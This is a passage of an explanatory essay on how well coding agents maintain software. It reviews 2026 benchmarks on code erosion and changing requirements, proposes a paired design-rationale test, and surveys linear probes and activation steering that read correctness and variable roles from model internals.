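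In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. At first the tool handles only Python files and simple text patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every function will have to rewrite much of the program at the second checkpoint and again at the last.

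None of the 15 models got through any problem without failing a test. GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, including those carried over from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. It passed 28.1% of checkpoints when the older tests were excluded, and 66.8% when only the core behaviour in the specification counted. The first score is strict because one unrepaired mistake at the second checkpoint makes every later checkpoint fail too.

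Orlanski and colleagues also measure how the structure of the code changes. They give each function a mass of *C* × √*L*, where *C* is the number of independent paths through it and *L* is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and 25 small ones with two paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have a combined mass of 25 × 2 × 4 = 200, so erosion is 0.5. If the next feature adds ten paths and 44 lines to the large function, its mass becomes 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64.

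Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding command-line options to a single function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. This looks a lot like the shapeless additions to Naur's compiler. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and rose over time in 53% of them, while the agents' code averaged 0.68. But the comparison is uneven, because the projects had survived long enough to attract contributors and review, and a checkpoint adds a whole feature while a commit may change a few lines. The finding that agents' code erodes five times faster per step therefore means little.

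It is also unclear whether erosion makes later changes fail. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT 5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the human average, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Code can have low erosion and still have a decision in the wrong place. Every agent worked only from its own code, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flawed earlier code from the difficulty of the later checkpoints.

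### Requirements given at once or in steps

In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents did worse when they got all the requirements at the start than when the requirements arrived over time. We would expect the reverse if unforeseen requirements were what makes maintenance hard. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks in 34 existing repositories, written mainly in five programming languages. One task adds a menu to the drawing program Excalidraw that creates connected shapes. The user later asks for the connecting lines to reroute while a shape is being dragged.

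Twelve models, all running in the agent software Claude Code, attempted every task in three ways. The agent received the requirements all at once, in steps, or in steps with reports of what had failed. The final tests were the same in all three cases. The table shows the share of tasks completed by four of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | All at once | In steps | In steps, with failure reports |
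|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.5% | 62.3% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9% | 37.7% | 63.9% |
| Hy3 | 21.3% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Average of all twelve | 40.3% | 51.6% | 64.1% |

The 11-point gain from working in steps is weak evidence that agents cope well with surprises. Each step gave the agent another turn at the same code. Before each new request, the evaluator also checked which of the requested behaviours already worked and asked only for the rest, so the agent could see from the request what was missing. The conversation also continued from step to step, so whatever the agent had worked out about the design could stay in its context. Agents in SlopCodeBench also return to their own code, but each checkpoint is a new session with a fixed specification, which may partly explain the benchmark's much lower scores.

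Of 147 groups of later requirements, 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests had supported, while 85 depended on information that the agent couldn't have had. When a requirement brought new information, agents got the new behaviour working at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. They had more trouble keeping the whole program working. Of the requirements that had passed and were checked again, 11.4% failed a later check. Agents fully recovered from only 15.4% of failed stages within the two corrections that Feng and colleagues allowed, and 20.9% of successful repairs to one requirement left another unmet.

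In three-quarters of the failed runs, the agent had not checked what a user would do, or had tested a stand-in for it. For example, an agent may test a new internal routine thoroughly while the live service still calls the old one. On the tasks that no model completed, almost a third of the failures came from components that handled the same information inconsistently, compared with 2.6% on the tasks that some models solved. Someone who could match each aspect of the world to all the code that handles it, as Naur required, would be much less likely to update one component and forget the others.

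### The same task from two starting points

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, which tests whether an agent's earlier work makes its later work harder. Neither of the previous two benchmarks shows this. SWE-Maintain has 100 episodes from 50 Python repositories, and each episode consists of three real changes from a project's history. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' versions of the earlier changes and once from its own. The request, the model and the hidden tests stay the same, and every attempt is a new session.

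Five coding systems, each with two models (GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 such pairs. The table shows the difference in success rate, in percentage points, when agents started from their own code. In the last column, success also requires passing the tests of all earlier changes.

| Later tasks | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
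| All | 1,996 | −5.6 | −14.0 |
| Agent's earlier code already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Agent's earlier code passes them | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |
| Passes them, and has not already solved the new task | 619 | −1.1 | +2.7 |

On the first change of each episode, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was +1.8 points, so chance variation between runs does not explain the losses. Two-thirds of the later tasks started from code in which the agent had left earlier tests failing. Agents almost never repaired these failures, and only 1.9% of these tasks ended with every test passing.

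Much of the 21.9-point loss follows from the definition, since an inherited failure counts against the agent until the agent repairs it. But agents also did worse on the new task itself. In one episode, an agent had to make a library for reading patches accept them as plain text. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. When asked next for a related feature, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach, and failed again. The same agent solved the second task when it started from the developers' version.

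These agents could not see the tests of earlier changes, whereas most projects commit a change and its tests together. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change. A team that reran old tests and rejected failed attempts would inherit fewer of these problems, so a well-run project would probably lose less than the 14 points measured here.

Pan and colleagues conclude that agent-written code that passes earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own. On the stricter measure, their 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to +6.1 points rules out a loss of more than half a point. On the new task alone, the interval is −3.8 to +1.6 points, so a loss of up to 3.8 points is also plausible.

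One of their cases resembles the kind of damage that worried Naur. A scheduling library that used the function xrange had to run on Python 3, which lacks it. The developer defined a replacement once for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the calls that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that change and for the next one. Later commits from the project's history added code that relied on the developer's replacement. When the agent next had to change how the library handles days of the week, eight of ten tests failed on its own version, in code unrelated to the request. The average over 619 pairs hides such cases. In 36 pairs, the agent met the stricter standard only when it started from the developers' code, and in 53 only when it started from its own.

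### Whether the two paired studies clash

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) also compared agents working from agent-written and human-written code, and they did find that agent code can be harder to work from even when it passes its tests. Their method, CodeThread, takes an issue from an existing benchmark and deletes the bodies of the functions the issue concerns. An agent rewrites the functions from a description. If the new code passes all the existing tests and does not already resolve the issue, the agent then tries to resolve it, once in its own version and once in the original human one.

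The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when agents built on their own code instead of human code.

| Benchmark | Shared issues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

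The FeatBench results cover only 16 issues, so a single issue could change each result by six points. Over all 406 shared issues and all four models, these figures average to a loss of about 5.5 points. Across the full set of issues, Patel and colleagues found 454 cases in which the two starting points gave different outcomes. Starting from the human code gave the better outcome in 64% of them, a split that is unlikely to be due to chance.

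CodeThread finds a loss of about 5.5 points on code that passes its tests, while SWE-Maintain finds no measurable loss. The results differ partly because the two studies differ in how closely the next task relates to earlier changes. In CodeThread, the next issue concerns functions the agent has just rewritten. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later tasks are independent of the earlier changes, and only 122 involve a file that an earlier developer patch had changed. If agent-written code causes trouble mainly when someone has to modify it, SWE-Maintain would show a smaller effect.

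The size of the work also differs. SWE-Maintain's repositories have a median of 1,744 lines, and the median developer patch changes 17 lines. In CodeThread, the average loss was about 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is mostly small bug fixes, and 6.8 on SWE-bench Pro, where changes often span several files. A 3.8-point loss on the new task alone would be right at the limit of the range consistent with SWE-Maintain's results.

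Code that passes the existing tests may still behave differently from the code it replaced. Patel and colleagues found that agents often changed how a function checks its input or handles errors. For instance, the human version might raise an error for a missing value, while the agent's version continues with an empty one. The existing tests don't catch this difference, but a test for the next issue might. When only one version succeeded, such a change multiplied the odds that it was the human one by 1.83. A language-model judge could connect the failing test to the change in only about a fifth of the cases it examined, so most of the loss remains unexplained.

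On this reading, the studies mostly agree. Behaviour the agent got wrong earlier causes many of the later problems, and tests catch more of these errors in small programs with small changes than in large ones. To confirm this, someone would have to run one of the two designs on small and large repositories with the same models. CodeThread's models are also older than SWE-Maintain's, which may account for some of the difference.

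Both studies also found that standard measures of code quality are poor predictors of how later changes go. In CodeThread, the complexity and length of the agent's first version did not help predict which foundation would do better. In SWE-Maintain, neither the size nor the complexity of the agent's earlier change was associated with harm to the next task. These results, along with the drop in GPT 5.5's score when it wrote tidier code, suggest that complexity scores can't replace a judgement like the one Naur's group A made when it read group B's drafts.

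### Short sequences and slow decay

Naur's compiler took about ten years to reach the state he described, whereas SWE-Maintain follows three changes and CodeThread two. An agent can read all of a 1,744-line program in one session and rebuild most of what it needs to know, which is hardly possible with the 200,000 lines of Naur's monitoring system. SWE-Maintain found no measurable loss, but this is weak evidence about large programs that agents maintain for years.

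The loss on the new task may grow as changes accumulate. In SWE-Maintain, it rose from 4.0 points at the second change to 7.2 at the third. But two measurements are too few to establish a trend, and these figures include the code with inherited failures. SlopCodeBench has longer sequences but no human code for comparison.

A longer study would also need a better measure of damage to the design. All these benchmarks measure whether the next agent succeeds, and an agent may succeed on a damaged design by adding one more special case. Naur's compiler presumably kept working while its structure lost its value. Researchers might detect such decay by having agents maintain one copy of a large program through several dozen changes while its original developers maintain another. Periodically, the developers would draft the same new feature for both copies and record how much of the existing design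 they could still use. This would be expensive and would still cover months at most.

### A test with paired reasons

A test can be stricter than these and much shorter if the right change depends on the reason for the code's design. The following test, which is an illustration and not a published benchmark, extends the experiment with two copies of the pump's repository. It resembles the distinction test in the taxi study, but uses design rationales instead of street corners.

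The test consists of many pairs of repositories. The two repositories in each pair have identical code but different recorded reasons for it, so the same request calls for a different change in each. The agent gets a point only if it makes the right change in both. An agent that uses only the code makes the same change in both, so it scores zero.

In the pump, the interface and the motor driver each check the rate against their own stored limit. Both copies receive the same request, to add a lower maximum rate for children. The records differ in one incident report:

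- In copy A, a memory fault once raised the interface's limit, and only the motor driver's separate limit prevented an overdose.
- In copy B, a pharmacist once raised the limit through the interface, as the hospital's procedure allows. The motor driver still had the old value and stopped an infusion that the patient needed. An independent hardware cut-off now prevents overdoses.

Neither report includes instructions for how the agent should handle a limit for children. A programmer who understood both copies would store that limit separately in each component of copy A. In copy B, they would store it once for both components to read, because a second stored value could cause another stoppage.

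The hidden tests set the children's limit to 50 millilitres an hour, raise the interface's stored value to 80, and request a rate of 60. The motor must not run in copy A, where the higher value represents a fault, but it must run in copy B, where that value represents a pharmacist's decision. No single patch can therefore pass in both copies.

An agent that ignores the records can still get a pair right by chance if its edits vary. Suppose it stores separate limits with probability *q* in each copy. It is right in copy A with probability *q* and in copy B with probability 1 − *q*, so it gets the pair right with probability *q*(1 − *q*). This probability is zero if the agent always makes the same choice and highest, at 1/4, when *q* = 1/2. The table compares four invented agents.

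| Agent | Right in copy A | Right in copy B | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stores separate limits | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always stores one limit | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Uses the reason, with some mistakes | 90% | 80% | 85% | 72% |

With 40 pairs, the agent that chooses at random would get ten right on average, and 16 or more less than 3% of the time. Repeating the runs makes a point harder to earn by chance. If a point requires three correct runs in each copy, an agent that ignores the records has at most a (1/4)³ chance of earning it, or about 1.6%.

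Before using the pairs, the experimenter would have to check that engineers who had read the records but not the hidden tests agree on the right change for each copy, and drop any pair on which they disagree. The two reports should be about equally long and equally alarming, so that the agent can't choose by length or tone. Across the set, the safer-looking change should be wrong as often as it is right.

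A third copy provides a further check, which corresponds to the compression test. It gives the same reason as copy A but in a different document, for example a hazard analysis instead of an incident report. The agent should make the same kind of change there as in copy A. If it doesn't, it was probably reacting to the wording.

An experimenter can also lengthen the test without ten years of maintenance. The agent would read the incident report in its first session, make several unrelated changes in later sessions, and only then receive the request for a children's limit. The experimenter could vary the number of changes in between to measure how long the reason keeps affecting what the agent does.

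## What can be read from the model's internal activations

Behavioural tests can underestimate or overestimate what a model understands. The taxi model trained on random walks gave illegal directions although its activations held an accurate map of Manhattan, and a coding agent that doesn't understand a design can still produce the right patch by repeating a familiar pattern. Researchers therefore also examine activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. This requires the model's weights, so most researchers work on models that anyone can download. The studies below all use fairly small models.

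### The residual stream and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers also bring in information from earlier tokens. After the model processes the line in the pump's motor driver that compares the rate with the limit, the vector at the end of that line may reflect the line itself, other files, and a test report from much earlier in the session.

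A linear probe tests whether these vectors contain a particular piece of information. The experimenter collects many vectors *h* and labels each one, for example with 1 if the program passes its tests at that moment and 0 if it fails. Training then fits a classifier of the form

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. The experimenter then tests the probe on vectors from tasks that weren't used to train it. A probe this simple can't run a program or do much reasoning of its own, so if it succeeds, the language model has probably done most of the computation needed to predict the label.

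Studies usually report a probe's AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three passing programs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failing ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The probe ranks five of the six pairs correctly (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC differs from accuracy, the share of programs the probe classifies correctly, which also depends on where the experimenter sets the cut-off.

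### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe's good score may reflect what the probe learned in training more than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes that identified each word's part of speech from the vectors of an earlier language model. For comparison, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these random labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label.

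A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A more complex probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which is 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one. The complex probe did about as well as the linear one on the real task, but it could have memorised most of its answers.

Many studies use a simpler control, shuffling the labels at random and checking that the probe's accuracy on new data falls to chance. This catches some faults in the procedure, such as test data that slipped into training. But nobody can predict random labels for new cases, so nearly any probe passes. The control can't show whether a probe detects a property of the program or just a phrase in the text that correlates with it.

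In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a small model on 500,000 short programs that steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with commands such as "move" and "turnRight". In the training text, each program came after five pairs of grids showing the world before and after it ran, but never the states in between. The model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. Jin and Rinard applied probes to its activations as it wrote, to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether it faced an obstacle. A linear probe averaged 63.2% accuracy over the three, and a probe with two hidden layers averaged 82.3%.

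Jin and Rinard tested whether the vectors merely list the commands so far, with the probe learning to carry them out. They changed what the commands mean, recomputed where the robot would be, and trained new probes on the same vectors. If the vectors held only a list, the new meanings should be as easy to learn as the old. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 57.3% when left and right turns swapped meanings, and to 53.1% when every command changed. The vectors therefore reflected the true meanings more than the new ones. The larger probe's accuracy fell by only 1.7 and 6.2 points, so it was evidently able to do much of the computation itself.

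They also tested whether the probes could predict states that the program had not yet reached. The baseline assumed that the robot's state would not change. It was right 83.9% of the time one command ahead and 75.6% two commands ahead, while the best probe was right 79.2% and 77.3% of the time. The probe therefore beat the baseline only at two commands ahead, by 1.7 points.

### Probing coding agents at work

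Real repositories are much harder to study because the agent sees only part of the code and keeps changing it. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) ran two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and all 731 of SWE-bench Pro, with up to ten attempts at each task. This produced 22,714 trajectories (logged runs), with a median of 52 steps and two edits.

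After every edit, they saved the program and recorded whether it parses or compiles, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether fewer tests fail than at the start, and whether a test that passed at the start now fails. These four labels apply until the next edit. They trained linear probes on 22.4 million vectors, taken from every fifth token the agent wrote, and never split attempts at the same task between the training and test data.

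The table shows the AUC at the best of the five layers they examined, with the AUC at the first layer in brackets.

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses or compiles | 0.57 (0.50) | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.78 (0.76) | 0.74 (0.73) |
| Passes the tests | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.65) | 0.73 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.66) |
| Fewer tests fail | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.81 (0.65) | 0.72 (0.66) | 0.84 (0.74) |
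| Causes a regression | 0.68 (0.55) | 0.72 (0.53) | 0.75 (0.68) | 0.79 (0.71) |

Every probe fell to about 0.50 with shuffled labels. The signal for passing the tests was strongest in the middle layers, and probes trained on one benchmark also worked on the other. Qwen's probes scored about 0.77 or 0.78 on the other benchmark, compared with 0.83 when trained and tested on the same one.

The parsing result is probably superficial. On SWE-bench Pro, a probe did almost as well at the first layer, where the model has barely processed the text, as at any other layer. Its accuracy also dropped close to chance when it was transferred. SWE-bench Pro includes several programming languages, and compilation failures may be more common in some of them, so the probe may just be detecting the language.

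None of the four properties concerns the reasons behind the code. The two copies of the pump's repository contain identical code, so all four labels are identical, and even a perfect probe for those labels could not distinguish the copies. The labels wouldn't distinguish a good patch from a harmful one either, since merging the pump's two dose checks breaks no test.

### Simpler explanations for the signal

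The results are limited even as evidence about tests, because a probe could score well on three of the four properties by detecting whether the agent has started editing. Silva and colleagues include the part of each run before the agent's first edit. Each task starts with failing tests by design, so every vector from that stage is labeled "does not pass", and the labels "fewer tests fail" and "causes a regression" must be negative there too.

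A probe that detects only whether an edit has happened can still score well. Suppose 40% of the vectors come from before the first edit, and half of the later ones belong to a passing program. Out of every 100 vectors, 30 are then positive and 70 are negative, with 40 of the negatives from before the edit and 30 from after. The probe ranks each positive above the 40 earlier negatives and ties it with the 30 later ones, so its AUC is (40 + 15)/70, or about 0.79. It would also transfer well between benchmarks, since an agent that has begun editing probably looks much the same in both.

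Test output in the context is another possible source of the probe's signal, because the residual stream can carry it forward. The benchmark's own tests stay hidden, but the repository's existing tests and any the agent writes will often agree with them. Silva and colleagues took vectors only from text the agent wrote, but an agent that has just seen a test report tends to write about it, so a probe may be picking up "all tests pass" from a few lines earlier. They define a latent program representation as something separate from the visible text, but they don't report a classifier trained on that text alone, which would show how much the activations add.

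Their data would allow a stricter test. The experimenter could keep only vectors recorded between an edit and the next test run, and compare attempts at the same task. If a probe could still distinguish the attempts that had fixed the program from those that hadn't, neither the test output nor the agent's progress would explain its success.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a partial precedent. It describes probes that predict whether a vector taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model when transplanted. Vectors from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could have scored well using position alone. Shuffling the real labels among vectors at the same position removed that advantage, and all 50 probes in the main comparison beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

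### Predicting the outcome of later edits

Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's properties up to 50 steps later. When the probes predicted whether Laguna's program would pass the tests, the AUC started at about 0.77 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.82 on SWE-bench Pro. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps ahead, and to about 0.52 and 0.60 at 50 steps. The researchers use the term "latent programming horizon" for how far ahead the probes can predict, and conclude that agents represent programs they have not yet written.

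However, a label often stays the same for 25 steps, because a typical run contains only a few edits. A probe that reads only the present can then predict the future quite well. Suppose it ranks the current state with an AUC of *a*, and a share *s* of the labels is unchanged some steps later. If both labels are equally common and equally likely to change, its AUC for the later state is

0.5 + (a − 0.5)(2s − 1)

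With *a* = 0.77 and 60% of labels unchanged, this gives 0.55. With *a* = 0.82 and 75% unchanged, it gives 0.66. Both results nearly match the published values at 25 steps, and neither requires any anticipation. This is only a rough check, because the true shares of unchanged labels are unknown and the labels are probably not balanced. But it shows why the study needed a baseline like Jin and Rinard's, or a separate score for cases where the label changes.

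The difficulty of the task may also contribute, since it stays the same throughout a run. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes on hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. For Qwen3-4B on 444 programming problems, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.881 whether the first attempt would pass.

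Di Cicco found that prompt length alone predicted success with an AUC of 0.657, perhaps because harder problems need longer descriptions. Di Cicco then fitted a straight-line relationship between prompt length and each of the vector's 2,560 numbers and subtracted the part that length explained. The probe still reached an AUC of 0.842, so it relies on more than length, but the study has no comparable control for difficulty. The benchmark sorts its problems into easy, medium and hard, so a follow-up could train and test the probe within one of these groups.

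The probe also can't predict which attempts at a problem will succeed, because the model computes the vector from the prompt alone and the vector is the same for every attempt. It can only indicate whether the model tends to solve such problems. This is useful as a warning, but it is knowledge about the task rather than about a program, since no program exists yet.

Other researchers have examined a model's internal vectors for code it has already written. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) used these vectors to choose among several candidate programs, which worked better than taking the model's first answer. They leave open whether the signal they used reflects the logic of the code or surface patterns that tend to appear in correct code.

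### Variable roles and the surface of the code

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, made the comparison with visible text that the agent study lacks. They probed for the role a variable plays, using eleven roles from the psychology of programming. A "gatherer", for example, accumulates a total, and a "most-wanted holder" keeps the best value found so far. They tested five models on pairs of variables, one with the role and one that looked similar but lacked it.

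For every role and every model, probes on the residual stream beat classifiers given only the variable's name or only the preceding code, though sometimes by a small margin. For the most-wanted holder, the probes had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the classifier given only the code (guessing would score 0.5). Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered the probes' AUC by less than two points, so the probes did not depend on names like "total" and "best".

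In a harder test, Vasson and colleagues edited the code so that the variable no longer played its role. The probes scored the original higher than the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the classifier that saw only the code. But at the cut-off chosen beforehand, the probes still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. The probes picked up a signal that responds to what the code does, but it is too imprecise to use as a detector.

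Of the properties in these studies, a role is the closest to a purpose, but it is still a fact about what the code does, and a careful reader could find it in the program text. A probe could identify both of the pump's limits as values that stay fixed after start-up without any information about why there are two.

### Information the model cannot yet use

Finding information in the activations doesn't show that the model can use it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured the gap between when information is present and when the model can use it. They gave models short Python programs whose answer is a single digit, and trained a probe at each layer to find the correct digit. They also inserted the vector from each layer into a second run of the model, whose prompt contained the question but not the code. If the remaining layers produced the right digit,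 the model could use the information in the vector.

In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe could find the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could use it, a gap of 38% of the model's depth. Across sixteen models, the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. Some answers never became usable. When Chen and colleagues nested function calls three deep instead of one, the model reached and kept the right answer in 2.5% of programs, down from 61.1%, although the probe could first find the answer at about the same layer.

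In other cases, the model reached a usable answer, but later layers corrupted it. Copying the earlier vector into a later layer restored the right answer in 47.8% of these cases. The programs were tiny, and a design constraint is less clear-cut than a digit, but the result suggests one way an agent could break a constraint it has just read, as the agents in SWE-Shield did. The constraint might be present in the activations but not in a form that affects the patch.

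### Changing the activations

Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by altering that information in its activations and watching the output. The usual method is steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) found that renaming a variable could make a code model predict the wrong data type, and that steering restored correct predictions. The model could evidently work out the type, but the unhelpful name had interfered.

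Correctness in general has proved harder to steer. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, found a direction in the small model Gemma-2-2b that was more active before the model wrote correct programs. Adding it fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs and broke 14.66% of correct ones. At those rates, steering every program would help only if the model got more than 78% of them wrong. Removing the direction broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated direction. However, much of the output turned into comments or empty text, so the model may need this direction to write any code at all.

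Vasson and colleagues had the same problem with variable roles. In the largest model they altered, removing a direction associated with a role eliminated the role from 131 of 187 programs, but only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across their experiments, random directions produced working programs with a changed role about as often as the role directions did.

Steering can also improve agents in real repositories. *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (2026) describes adjusting the strength of steering at each turn, which helped agents resolve more tasks on two benchmarks. The underlying method is meant to stop agents from thinking too long or acting too hastily, so it doesn't test what they have understood about a design.

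Even when steering has the intended effect, it may do so only by changing the activations far more than the model normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared successful steering directions with the changes that occur naturally when a model switches tasks. The steering directions were 77 times as large in one model and 26 times as large in another, and steering had almost no effect when scaled down to the natural size.

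Shih and colleagues also found an edit that did change what the model was computing from. They trained models to track a hidden state through a series of moves and to write down the state after each move. Then they altered the activations at one written state while leaving the text unchanged. The model's next state followed from the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in the other. With random edits, this happened about 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

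### Probing for design rationale

No published study appears to have looked for design rationale in a model's activations, and existing work on rationale concerns text. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), for instance, five models wrote out the reasons behind decisions in 100 architecture problems from online discussions. The methods above could be adapted to activations, as in the following proposed experiment, which nobody has run.

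The experimenter would start with pairs of repositories like those in the paired-reasons test. In the pump example, the motor driver's separate limit prevented an overdose after a memory fault in copy A and blocked a pharmacist's legitimate change in copy B. The agent would read the records and then the motor driver's code, which is identical in both copies. The experimenter would then test whether a probe can identify which reason applies, using only the vectors from the code.

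This would be too easy by itself. The agent has just read the records, so its activations may carry traces of words like "memory" and "pharmacist". Three precautions would help:

- The training and test sets should contain different repositories, with different kinds of reason expressed in different words. A probe trained on banking and warehouse software would have to work on the pump.
- A classifier that sees only the text of the records should get the same training and the same test. The probe has to beat it.
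- A second probe should look for an irrelevant fact from the same records, such as which company supplied the motor.

The last precaution adapts Hewitt and Liang's subtraction. Suppose that at the motor driver's check, the probe for the reason has an AUC of 0.85. If the probe for the supplier has 0.80, the model is carrying forward nearly everything it has read, with little preference for the reason. If the supplier probe has only 0.55, the model has selectively carried the reason forward to the code where it matters. The experimenter should also repeat the comparison in unrelated code, such as the screen's colour settings, where the reason should have no such advantage over the supplier.

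The experimenter next alters the decoded reason to test whether the agent uses it. While the agent works on copy B, the experimenter shifts its activations towards the values typical of copy A, without changing the text. The shift is no larger than the natural difference between activations on the two copies. If the agent uses the reason, its patch should change in a way that depends on the request.

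| Request | Patch if the reason is protection against a memory fault | Patch if the reason is as in copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Add a lower limit for children | Stores the limit separately in each component | Stores it once for both |
| Let a pharmacist raise the limit from the screen | Also requires a separate confirmation at the motor driver | Raises the limit for both components at once |
| Translate the error messages | Same patch | Same patch |

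The variety of requests matters for the same reason as the changed moves in the experiment by Shih and colleagues. An edit that only made the agent more likely to duplicate code would produce the right patch for the first request, but it would not explain a confirmation step in the second and might add needless duplication in the third.

For each request, the experimenter would measure how often the altered agent produces the patch that suits copy A, then subtract the rate after a random edit of the same size. If the rates were 65% and 10%, the effect would be 55 percentage points. Only patches that pass the ordinary tests should count, because the work on variable roles shows that an edit can easily change a program by breaking it. The reverse edit, from A towards B, should have the opposite effect.

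A transformer can also look back at the incident report while it writes the patch, so it may not have to store the reason in its vectors for the motor driver's code. In that case, altering those vectors would have no effect even if the agent uses the reason correctly. The experimenter could prevent later tokens from drawing on the report directly. If the agent still made the right change, the reason would have to be in what it had computed since reading the report.

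A failure of the probe would be harder to interpret than a success, because the model might hold the reason in a form that a linear probe can't read, or spread it over many tokens. If the probe succeeded but the edit had no effect, the information might be present but unused, as in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), where a probe could detect a type of reasoning failure on medical questions but none of 29 steering set-ups corrected it. Before drawing that conclusion about the pump, the experimenter would have to show that the agent's unaltered patches differ between copies A and B. If they don't, the reason isn't affecting the patches, so the edit can't test how the agent uses it.

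## Whether written files can carry the theory from one session to the next

A coding agent starts each session in a worse position than Naur's group B, which had the documents and could also ask group A. The agent has only the repository and whatever notes people or earlier sessions left in it. Naur thought no document could pass on a program's theory. The practical question for a project that uses agents is how much of it the project's files do pass on, which several studies from 2026 help to answer.

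Many of these notes are in context files. The infusion pump's context file might say that the motor driver is in a folder called "motor", and add a rule that code in "motor" must not import anything from "interface". The driver's location is a fact about the code's structure that an agent could find by looking, but the rule is a design constraint that it could not infer with certainty from the code alone.

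### Good maps and poor rulebooks

In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. They checked path claims, which name a file or folder, and dependency rules, which limit which parts of a program may import which others. Ghimire and Damian call the path claims the map and the dependency rules the rulebook.

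For the map, a program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the project. It could not find 2,182 of them (5.3%), but many of these were invented examples or paths on users' own computers, not mistakes. Ghimire reviewed 180 of the claims whose paths were missing and judged 42% to be real errors, which gives an estimated error rate of about 2.2% (0.053 × 0.42). The same method gave 3.5% for the same projects' README files, which are written for people.

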